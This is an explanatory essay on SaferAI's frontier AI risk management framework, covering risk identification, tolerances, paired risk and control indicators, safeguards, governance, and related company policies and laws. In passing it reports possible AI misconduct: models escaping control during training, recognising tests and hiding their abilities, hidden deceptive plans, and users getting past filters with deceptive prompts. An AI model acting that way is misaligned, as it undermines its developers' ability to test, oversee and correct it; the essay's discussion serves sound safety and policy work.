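# SaferAI's frontier AI risk management framework and its four components

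## What the framework is and why SaferAI proposed it

The SaferAI framework is a proposal for how developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, should find, measure and limit the dangers of those systems. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published it in February 2025. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and has four components. Risk identification is the search for ways a system could do harm. In risk analysis and evaluation, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and turns that limit into things it can measure. Risk treatment consists of the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

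SaferAI is involved in the industry it writes about. Its founder, Siméon Campos, has worked on AI standards in international and European standards bodies. In an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said that SaferAI advises governments and companies and co-wrote the safety framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI also rates such frameworks.

### Company safety frameworks, from promise to law

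SaferAI set out to improve company safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers say how they will manage severe risks. These go back to 2023, when ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, was promoting "responsible scaling policies". ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Practices* defines such a policy as one that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its present safeguards, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that year, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. These frameworks mostly work by triggers. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help with building a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it.

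Campos objected almost immediately in an October 2023 post, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He compared the new policies with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management standard, and found core parts missing. Anthropic had written that a model at its third safety level was unlikely to be able to persist on its own in the real world. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant a chance of one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. He thought the first two alarming and doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the third. He also complained that the policies had no procedure for making the list of dangers complete, and that ARC Evals' version let a company race ahead if it thought its rivals were more reckless. He wanted such policies renamed "voluntary safety commitments".

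A commenter under the post agreed that the policies fell short, but thought Campos should have focused on whether writing them into law now would make stricter law easier or harder to pass later. The commenter expected it to be easier, because there would be more opportunities for new regulation as AI became more important to the economy. *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation*, an essay defending the policies, similarly argued that good ones could reduce risk dramatically, but that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation.

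Later events have supported the defenders on this narrow point, though the early policies may or may not have had much to do with it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The European Union finished its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is optional, but developers can use the Code to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to enforce them from 2 August 2026.

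The Code requires much more than the early policies offered. Every signatory must address four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies must write scenarios of how each risk could arise, analyse the risk, and determine whether it is acceptable. Campos adds that they must estimate the level of risk, if only as a range, make an executive responsible for each risk, and report serious incidents. He considers the Code a large improvement on SaferAI's own framework. He also noticed that company representatives gave it far higher priority than the Seoul promises, which is some evidence that companies take voluntary commitments less seriously when no law backs them.

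California took a lighter approach. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks. As California puts the law into practice, it must still decide how detailed a company's document must be. SaferAI's question of what a good framework contains has become more pressing since 2025 because several governments now ask for one.

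### Five steps and four components

SaferAI's framework starts from Tzvi Raz and David Hillson's 2005 review of risk management standards. According to Campos and colleagues, most industries share five steps, which can be illustrated with a nuclear reactor. The first is planning, which means setting a risk limit and assigning responsibilities. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires designs in which core damage would occur no more than once in 10,000 years, a figure Campos quoted in the 2023 post. Identification means listing what could lead to such damage, such as a failed pump or a lost power line. In analysis, engineers estimate the probability and consequences of each item and rank them. Treatment means adding safeguards, such as a second pump or a backup generator, to bring the total risk under the limit. Control and monitoring continue for as long as the reactor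 runs, and if pumps fail more often than the engineers assumed, they have to revise the analysis.

Campos and colleagues include these steps in their four components and match both the steps and the components to the four functions in the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute.

| Raz and Hillson's steps | NIST's functions | SaferAI's components |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Map | Risk identification |
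| Analysis, with the setting of acceptable levels (from Planning) | Measure | Risk analysis and evaluation |
| Treatment, with Control and monitoring | Manage | Risk treatment |
| The rest of Planning: roles, responsibilities, governance structure | Govern | Risk governance |

The paper moves the setting of acceptable risk levels from general planning to sit alongside the risk analysis, because the right unit may differ between dangers, such as money lost for hacking and lives lost for biological threats. It also makes governance a separate component, as NIST does. AI developers mostly set their own risk limits, whereas in aviation an outside regulator sets them, so Campos and colleagues want developers' internal governance structure spelled out.

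The SaferAI framework follows the pattern of ISO 31000, which runs from setting criteria through identifying, analysing and evaluating risks to treating them, with monitoring and reporting alongside. However, the paper's reference list does not include ISO 31000, so the framework's debt to ISO standards is less direct than the resemblance suggests. The paper does cite ISO/IEC 31010, a catalogue of assessment techniques from which it takes its definition of risk identification. It also cites two AI standards, but only as material developers could use: ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems. The framework also treats risk differently from ISO 31000, which defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. The SaferAI framework is concerned with the probability and severity of harm, which is how safety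 standards for products such as medical devices define risk. Campos had already reported in 2023 that experts from the medical device industry thought ISO 31000 and its AI version extremely weak.

### The case that companies lag

Campos and colleagues first observe that company safety frameworks generally do not refer to the risk management literature. This alone proves little, since a company can manage risk well without citing anyone, and Anthropic did borrow from an older field when it modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. Their more serious criticisms are that the companies have no well-defined risk tolerance (a level of risk they commit not to exceed), do not assess risks in numbers, even rough ones, and do not search for risks systematically. They base these criticisms on two analyses from 2024, one by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a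 think tank, and one by SaferAI itself.

In October 2025, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) provided a fuller comparison, going step by step through the documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The thresholds were mostly qualitative, and the companies seldom explained why they set them where they did or tied them to likelihood and consequences. It was unclear whether a given tier represented the same amount of risk for biological weapons as for automated AI research. To identify risks, the companies mostly used a list fixed beforehand. Campos and others from SaferAI co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support, though anybody can check it against the published documents.

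The memo also identified company practices that the standards could adopt. Some developers run a cheap early test whose result triggers the expensive one, and some provide for outside stress-testing or incident reports. General standards such as ISO 31000 rarely cover these practices. Campos believes that some laboratories estimate risk levels internally but keep the figures private for fear of bad publicity. The claim that companies lag is therefore well supported for their published documents but less so for their internal practice.

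Of the three gaps, Campos and colleagues worry most about the missing risk tolerance, because without one, risk can keep rising while safeguards become less and less adequate. Suppose that each new model raises the yearly chance of a disaster by a fifth, and that the company treats each increase as negligible. After ten models the chance is about six times what it was, though nobody decided to accept that level of risk. A fixed ceiling would have stopped the increases at some point. This could happen in practice, because several companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, and the baseline may be their own previous model or a competitor's.

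Safeguards can be weakened in the same way. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its third security standard so that it no longer covered theft by insiders. The company said it had revised its view of the risk. Campos suspected that the standard had also proved harder to meet than expected. Anthropic had not stated a risk tolerance, so outsiders could only guess which explanation was right. A stated tolerance would have required the company to show that the risk stayed under the limit after the change.

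### Whether the methods of older industries carry over

The framework assumes that what works for nuclear reactors and aircraft also works for AI. Campos's reason is that the chemical industry, aviation and nuclear power handle very different hazards but have arrived at the same high-level risk management steps, which suggests that the steps do not depend on the hazard.

But those industries had two advantages that AI developers lack. First, they could learn from accidents. Campos wrote in 2023 that aviation raised its standards over decades, "crashes after crashes", and he credits incident reports with showing that human error, more than mechanical failure, caused most accidents. An industry can learn this way only if society survives the accidents, and the dangers experts have raised about frontier AI include human extinction. The second advantage is timing, since an aircraft poses no risk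 of a crash until it flies, whereas a model might conceivably escape control while its developer is still training it.

The other advantage was that a reactor's design stays much the same for decades, whereas a new AI model can have abilities that nobody planned for. For example, nobody predicted that language models would become able to learn from the text a user gave them. Once they could, a developer who had assumed that dangerous knowledge could come only from the training data was misjudging the risk. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and AI changes substantially several times in that period.

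*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the misfit. It lists 39 open problems and classes at least 18 of them as conflicts with established risk management, rather than gaps in the science or failures to apply accepted practice. Henry Papadatos, SaferAI's managing director, co-wrote the paper, so the list comes partly from people who want established risk management to work for frontier AI.

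Standard risk management is hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, largely because it starts from a product's intended use. In a hazard and operability study, a method used in chemical plants, a team takes each flow or temperature in a design and asks what would happen if there were more of it, less of it, or none. The method relies on a design intent to compare these deviations against, and a general-purpose model barely has one. The usual tests don't solve this problem because they measure what a model can do rather than how likely someone is to be harmed.

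Evidence about safeguards is thin too. Engineers can look up how often relief valves stick, but nobody has comparable figures for "unlearning", a technique that strips dangerous knowledge out of a trained model, and attackers can often bring the knowledge back. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. Incident databases are a poor guide to how likely different incidents are, because they collect whatever drew public attention. Ziosi and colleagues doubt whether safety cases, the structured arguments for a system's safety that many industries use, suit a technology that changes this fast, because such arguments cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

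An industry in which learning from disasters would be too dangerous has to do more of its thinking beforehand. SaferAI's framework places most of the work before the final training run, when developers work out the risk scenarios, set their risk tolerance and thresholds, and forecast the safeguards the model will need. The forecast relies on scaling laws, which are regularities that let a developer predict performance from the computing power it plans to use. Campos and colleagues recommend starting early because strong security takes a long time to build, and because a team that begins well before release is under less commercial pressure to cut corners. During training, developers take measurements and carry out an open-ended search for surprises.

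Nuclear power is a better precedent than aviation. In the 1970s, reactors had failed too rarely to calculate the true accident rate from past failures, so engineers estimated it by working out how the failures of individual parts could combine. Campos cited this example in 2023 to counter the claim that AI risk is too poorly understood to estimate.

This supports the steps more than the numbers. Reactor analysts had few meltdowns to count, but they had plenty of pumps and valves to study, and they knew the physics that connected them. Campos conceded in the same post that people can show a nuclear plant's risk is small largely because they understand how plants work and fail, and he did not think anyone understood language models that way. It is also hard to prepare for risks nobody has thought of, which is why the SaferAI framework relies so heavily on the open search during training. A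 record is beginning to build up for hacking, where Singer and colleagues note that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But there is no such record for a pandemic started with an AI's help or for loss of control, and waiting for one would mean waiting for the harm the framework is meant to prevent.

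## How risks are identified and turned into measurable limits

### Finding the risks

A developer that follows the SaferAI framework starts with known risks from catalogues such as MIT's AI Risk Repository. Campos and colleagues let the developer drop a listed risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the developer must write down its reasons. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, for instance, so a company could not drop that risk just because its own staff found it far-fetched.

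Developers need open-ended red teaming to find dangers that nobody has noticed and that no catalogue therefore covers. In this kind of testing, testers probe the model without being limited to a list. Campos and colleagues want both employees and outsiders to do this, with enough expertise, time and access, and want developers to promise not to suppress what the outsiders find. Their example is long context, which lets a model learn from long texts that a user pastes in as well as from its training data. Testers who discover that ability have found a route to harm that the biological risk model left out, and the developer has to revise the risk model before relying on its numbers.

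The paper gives little advice on how to search for risks. It recommends a systematic method, cites the report OpenAI published with its GPT-4o model as a good foundation, and suggests sorting the findings in stages so that the serious ones get a thorough review. It has no rule for when testers have searched enough, so a company could stop early and still say it had complied.

The developer then builds risk models for the dangers it has found. Campos and colleagues borrow two kinds of diagram from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree starts from a first event and follows each possible sequence to its end. Suppose a criminal group gets access to a capable model. The model either finds a usable flaw in a power company's software or fails to, the company either notices the intrusion or misses it, and so on. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. For the company's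 control room to go dark, attackers need both a way in and malware that works on the equipment, and the way in could be a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. Analysts assign a probability to each branch and combine them into a probability for the whole. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of both diagrams to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

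Developers cannot model every scenario, so they are supposed to prioritise the most severe and probable ones. This restores some of the discretion that the strict rule on exclusions removed, because a risk can stay on the list without ever being modelled and so add nothing to the total.

### Setting a tolerance

The analysis begins with the risk tolerance, which Campos and colleagues eventually want to express as probability multiplied by severity. Until the field can do that, they would accept a harm described in words with a probability attached, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This illustrative limit is a thousand times looser than the American limit for reactor core damage, once in 10,000 years, though core damage may be a worse accident.

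The paper's examples do not quite match its definition, because they cap the probability of a given harm rather than probability times severity. For example, a cap of 1% per year on losses of $500 million or more would translate to an expected-loss limit of $5 million a year. A model with a 0.9% yearly chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage would meet the cap, but its expected loss would be $9 billion a year, 1,800 times that limit. The expected-loss rule also has an odd result, since it would allow a 50% chance of losing $10 million every year. For catastrophes, the cap seems the more dangerous rule to get wrong, because it doesn't account for how far a loss exceeds the threshold. Developers could fix this by setting several caps, with lower probabilities for larger losses.

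The Federal Aviation Administration sets a simple cap, requiring failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to happen less than once per billion flight hours. A cap works well in aviation because the harm from one crash has a rough upper limit, whereas no such limit is known for AI. The aviation cap also applies per flight hour, so the permitted number of failures grows with traffic, while a yearly tolerance for AI would stay the same however many people used the model.

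Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation, because it represents the risk society is willing to accept and so needs a democratically legitimate process. A practical reason is that no single developer can divide up the total risk among all developers. If five developers each keep their own risk at 1% a year, society faces a risk of nearly 5%.

Regulators have so far only partly defined how much risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it does not set an acceptable probability for one. In the meantime, Campos and colleagues want developers to set and publish a tolerance themselves, after consulting the public, and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A company that declines to set a tolerance still has one in effect, because the safeguards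 it chooses leave some level of risk.

### From the tolerance to thresholds

A developer cannot directly measure the yearly chance that a running model will cause a disaster, so it measures proxies instead. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk. It is usually a capability score, but it can also come from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A key control indicator (KCI) shows how well the safeguards work, for example how many times a month users get round them. The developer sets thresholds for the two in pairs, so if the model reaches a KRI threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching KCI threshold.

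Campos and colleagues give a fictional example that pairs a test score with a required safeguard. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must have security level 3 on a scale of how hard a model is to steal. The pair is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

The risk model is what connects the three quantities. More capability raises the residual risk and better safeguards lower it, so once a developer has fixed any two of the quantities, the third follows:

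- With a given tolerance and capability, the risk model gives the weakest safeguards that will do.
- With a given tolerance and set of safeguards, it gives the most capable model the developer may have.
- With a given capability and set of safeguards, it gives the residual risk, which is the lowest tolerance the developer could honestly claim to meet.

Campos and colleagues say that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice they can vary little besides capability. Developers who cannot reach a key control indicator (KCI) threshold are supposed to halt development until they can.

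In an invented example, criminals make two serious attempts a year to cause a certain disaster with a model's help. In each attempt, they have a chance *x* of getting past the model's safeguards, either by stealing the model or by using deceptive prompts. If they get past them, there is a 10% chance that the model's help makes the attempt succeed. The yearly chance of disaster is then about 2 × 10% × *x*, or 0.2*x*. With a tolerance of 1% a year, *x* can be at most about 5%. If a more capable model raises the chance of success to 40%, the yearly risk becomes about 0.8*x*, and *x* has to fall to about 1.25%. A developer that left *x* at 5% would be running a yearly risk of about 4%.

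Campos and colleagues suggest setting the 10% and 40% figures with a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. For example, the experts might work out which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a crime group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks then become the KRI. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, a score on these tasks would correspond to a real-world level of risk, provided the experts were right.

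The limit on *x* is very sensitive to that proviso, as the same invented case shows:

| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | Highest permitted *x* |
|---|---|
| 3% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 1.25% |

If the experts estimate 10% and the truth is 20%, the developer keeps *x* at 5%, believes it is exactly at its limit, and runs twice the risk it intended. If there are also four attempts a year instead of two, it runs four times the risk. But whenever the chance of success quadruples, *x* has to fall to a quarter of its previous value, however many attempts there are. The model is therefore better for working out how much safeguards must improve from one AI system to the next than for determining how strong they should have been to begin with.

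### Whether anyone can check the numbers

The main objection is that nobody can yet check these estimates against actual outcomes. Campos and colleagues largely concede this, writing that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how AI would cause harm and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. The framework therefore asked developers to do something that nobody knew how to do properly in early 2025.

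In December 2025, SaferAI published a general method for estimating AI risk quantitatively, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and applied it to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The researchers first choose representative attacks and break each one into steps. They use threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the risk when attacks involve little or no AI, and an expert reviews each baseline. Then they estimate how much AI adds to the risk. One set of these estimates came from a Delphi study with nine cybersecurity experts, and another came from language models playing the part of experts, with one human expert checking for implausible values.

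Jackson and colleagues use scores on Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, as the KRIs. The experts estimate how a score changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step succeeds and the size of the damage. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage instead of a single figure. Jackson and colleagues found that AI helped attackers across the types of attack they studied, in some cases by making new things possible and in others by letting attackers work faster or letting less skilled people take part.

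This improves on the fictional Cybench pair because a critic can now dispute a particular step, but it doesn't establish whether the totals are right. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list the unsolved problems, and validation was among the least developed areas, for lack of past disasters to compare the estimates with. Several of these researchers work at SaferAI, including two who helped write the 2025 framework, so people within SaferAI acknowledge these problems.

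The most awkward problem in setting limits is incomplete coverage. Any set of scenarios leaves out some routes to harm, and participants thought that many current methods therefore give a lower bound on the risk. But a developer needs an upper bound to show that the risk is below its tolerance.

Another problem is that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The error can be large. If an attack has three steps, each with a 20% chance of success, it works less than 1% of the time when the steps are independent, but 20% of the time when success at one step guarantees success at the others. Jackson and some of her co-authors have proposed representing a whole threat and the defences against it with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the chance of one event can depend on others.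 These handle dependence between inputs better, but the number of probabilities that somebody has to supply can grow exponentially.

The inputs also have weaknesses. Workshop participants worried that models can recognise when someone is testing them, and that benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the top. A saturated hacking test could not distinguish the 10% model in the invented example from the 40% one, though they need very different safeguards. The baseline is also getting harder to find, because attacks without AI are becoming rarer. The simulated experts are themselves language models, so using them to estimate the danger of language models is somewhat circular. Their estimates on hacking have been coherent and have pointed in plausible directions, but nobody has shown that they are accurate.

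Researchers can check parts of a risk model with an uplift study, in which they give novice hackers access to an AI model and measure how much better they do. They can then compare the result with the experts' guess for that step. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones affect the risk estimate, or build several risk models on different assumptions. These may produce different estimates of yearly damage even when the same safeguard reduces it most in each of them.

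On this evidence, risk models are already useful for comparing safeguards and finding the steps where an attacker is most likely to fail. They are much less reliable for certifying that a company's risk is below 1%. A company that drops the numbers and promises to act on "meaningful uplift" still has to decide how much uplift is meaningful, and outsiders then have no estimate to dispute. A developer can reasonably use the numbers if it takes the pessimistic end of the experts' range. In the invented example, that might mean limiting *x* to 1.7% when the typical estimate would allow 5%.

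### The dispute over perplexity

A good risk model still needs a KRI that tracks the danger, and an argument between AI companies in late 2026 showed how hard it is to pick one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). He wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in a post on 30 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

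OpenAI's proposal for "common limits" on training has the same if-then form as SaferAI's paired thresholds, with perplexity as the key risk indicator (KRI) and the ability to monitor models as the key control indicator (KCI). But it has no risk tolerance, and no risk model to connect the two indicators. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). It is hard to say how much risk a limit at that point would prevent.

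In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It can also reveal a change of pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) looked at OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

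Perplexity leaves out a large part of how companies now train models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it measures the raw model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work with other companies on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but he sees drawbacks in using loss to set a limit. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

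In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as at the frontier of those models (plausible range 35% to 75% of the frontier rate). If the same held at the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

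Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to a shared limit than they are. Measuring perplexity per character would remove that distortion, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text, and OpenAI took its test text from its internal code.

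Perplexity might work as an early warning, since a developer could run its hacking and biology tests sooner if perplexity dropped sharply. As the only KRI, it would fail in the way that matters most to the SaferAI framework, because GPT-4o and o3 would have needed the same safeguards even if o3 had been several times more likely to make an attack succeed.

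## How safeguards and company governance are meant to keep risk within the limits

### Three kinds of safeguard

In the SaferAI framework, risk treatment is the step in which a developer builds its safeguards. Campos and colleagues want the developer to decide how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it. A team can then replace one safeguard with another, as long as the key control indicator (KCI) still meets its threshold.

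Containment measures control access to the model, mostly through information security. For example, a company can keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on isolated machines so that thieves can't copy them. For a model that acts on its own, containment also means preventing it from escaping. The KCI is often a security level on a scale from the think tank RAND, where level 4 would protect against theft by states. Campos and colleagues count a level as valid only after outsiders have audited it.

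Deployment measures limit the harm from using a model. For instance, a filter can check each request and answer and block those that would help someone build a weapon. The KCI here is how often users get past the filter, and a developer will underestimate it unless its own testers are as good as the attackers. Anthropic aimed to find at least as many ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated attacker, compared its results with what outsiders found between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October.

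Developers need assurance processes once a model is capable of serious harm. Until then, a company can argue that its model is safe because it fails tests for dangerous capabilities. When the model starts passing them, the company needs positive evidence that the model won't cause harm. For example, if researchers could read a model's internal computations well enough to detect deception reliably, they could show that it had no hidden plan, which is stronger evidence than nobody having noticed one. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring progress by the share of a network's components that researchers can faithfully reverse-engineer. This seems a weak KCI, since the dangerous part could be among the components that nobody has explained.

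In early 2025, Campos and colleagues wrote that no assurance process gave high guarantees for large language models. They asked developers for a credible plan to create one, with its assumptions stated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in detail that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. It argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without anyone noticing, citing experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

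The report also lists ways the case could fail. Models may hide their abilities better, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Either would make the behavioural tests less reliable, so the case falls well short of a high guarantee. Its main claims also rely on phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", the kind of wording Campos objected to in 2023.

### Repeated measurement and the stopping rule

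A model can become dangerous during training, and people keep finding ways to make finished models more capable, for example by giving them new tools. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to keep measuring both key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs). Developers should schedule these measurements according to growth in computing power as well as elapsed time. Testers should try as hard as a real attacker would, including by giving the model more time to think, so that the result is an upper bound on the model's abilities. Independent experts should vet the test plan and run their own tests.

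The paper does not say how often testing is needed. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company relaxed its testing schedule in October 2024 from every three months of improvements to every six, or a fourfold increase in effective computing power if that came sooner. The shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests when they could have been improving the tests.

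If a model crosses a KRI threshold and its safeguards fall short of the matching KCI threshold, the developer must pause development until the safeguards meet it. Withholding the release would not be enough, because someone can steal an unreleased model, and the model might escape on its own.

A rule like this attaches serious consequences to a bad test result, which gives a company a reason not to find one. Anthropic has said that its early policy had this effect, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. SaferAI's outside testers would make it harder to fudge a score, but they would do less to prevent a company from choosing lenient assumptions for the risk model behind the threshold,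 which could happen long before anyone ran a test.

### One risk from planning to release

To see how the parts fit together, suppose the criminals in the invented case, who make two serious attempts a year, want to cause a regional blackout. The developer's tolerance is again 1% a year, and each attempt made with the current model's help has a 10% chance of success, so the safeguards may fail at most 5% of the time.

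While planning the next model, the developer uses scaling laws to forecast the model's score on the experts' hacking tasks. The forecast score corresponds to a 40% chance of success, which lowers that limit to 1.25%. The team allows 0.5% for theft of the model and 0.75% for deceptive prompts. Meeting the theft limit could require new hardware and staff vetting, which might take longer than the training run. If the developer waited for the test result before starting this work, it would have an expensive half-trained model that it could not store securely.

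Halfway through training, the model crosses the threshold. The security measures are ready, but testers can still trick the model 2.5% of the time. This brings the safeguards' total failure rate to 3% and the yearly risk to about 2.4%, so training stops.

Campos and colleagues want every developer to keep a risk register, a current record of each risk that all employees can consult. The entry for the blackout might look like this on the day training stops:

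| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | Head of the coding product |
| Risk before safeguards | About 64% a year |
| Risk after safeguards | About 2.4% a year (tolerance: 1%) |
| KRIs | Score on the hacking tasks; criminals' use of AI models |
| KCIs | Theft succeeds 0.5% of the time; deceptive prompts succeed 2.5% of the time |
| Mapping of KRIs to KCIs | At a 10% chance of success, safeguards may fail 5% of the time; at 40%, 1.25%. Either pair leaves a risk of about 1% a year |
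| Action plan | Hold training; filter team to cut successful prompts to 0.75%, with a deadline, staff and budget |

Once the filter team succeeds, training resumes and the company releases the model. Suppose somebody then publishes a tool that raises the chance of success to 50%. To stay within its limit, the developer now needs safeguards that fail no more than 1% of the time, so it is over the limit again even though it hasn't changed anything. Campos and colleagues also suggest setting thresholds on real events, such as hacking incidents caused by language models. If incidents passed the threshold, the developer would have to consider stronger safeguards even if its risk model still put the risk under 1%.

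### Who decides and who checks

Risk governance determines who fills in that register and who can challenge it. Campos and colleagues divide risk governance into six parts: decision-making, advice and challenge, culture, board oversight, audit and transparency.

Senior managers make the decisions. Each risk has an owner, a committee of executives handles the major choices, and all of them use go/no-go rules written in advance. A chief risk officer, with a team of specialists, advises them and challenges their reasoning. This officer must not own any of the risks. In the blackout case, the head of the coding product has a launch date to meet, and every week on hold costs money. If that person also judged whether the 2.5% figure was sound, they would have an incentive to find fault with the test so that training could restart.

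Anthropic separates these jobs less clearly. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how the company will respond. The officer also approves development and release decisions, proposes policy changes and settles how to interpret the policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would criticise each risk report, but in version 3.4 it promises only to ask for internal feedback.

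Culture matters because the people who notice a problem are often engineers several levels below the executives. Managers like to pass good news upwards, so the bad news may be missing by the time a report reaches the top. Campos and colleagues want anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, as in aviation. Anthropic has written policies for both, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

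The board oversees the executives, usually through an audit or risk committee, and is supposed to take a longer view than they do. At Anthropic, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust shares this role. The board and the Trust normally see a risk report after the executives have approved it. They must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other companies' models. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review.

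Auditors check whether the whole system works. Internal auditors can look into anything in the company and report to the board's audit committee, which keeps them independent of the teams they investigate. Outside auditors add technical expertise. The final part, transparency, covers what the company publishes about its risks to society, its governance and its incidents.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 overlaps with the audit component. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who have the same access as employees. Such evaluators could do some of the work that SaferAI assigns to outside auditors, but they would not replace internal auditors, who answer to the board.

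The scope of an outside review matters as much as whether a company allows one. Anthropic already commissions one roughly every year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the risk was acceptable.

### Stopping while competitors carry on

Anthropic's policy once contained something close to SaferAI's stopping rule. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved RAND's security level 4 to its recommendations for the industry. In return, it promised a risk report every three to six months and a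 public roadmap of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments.

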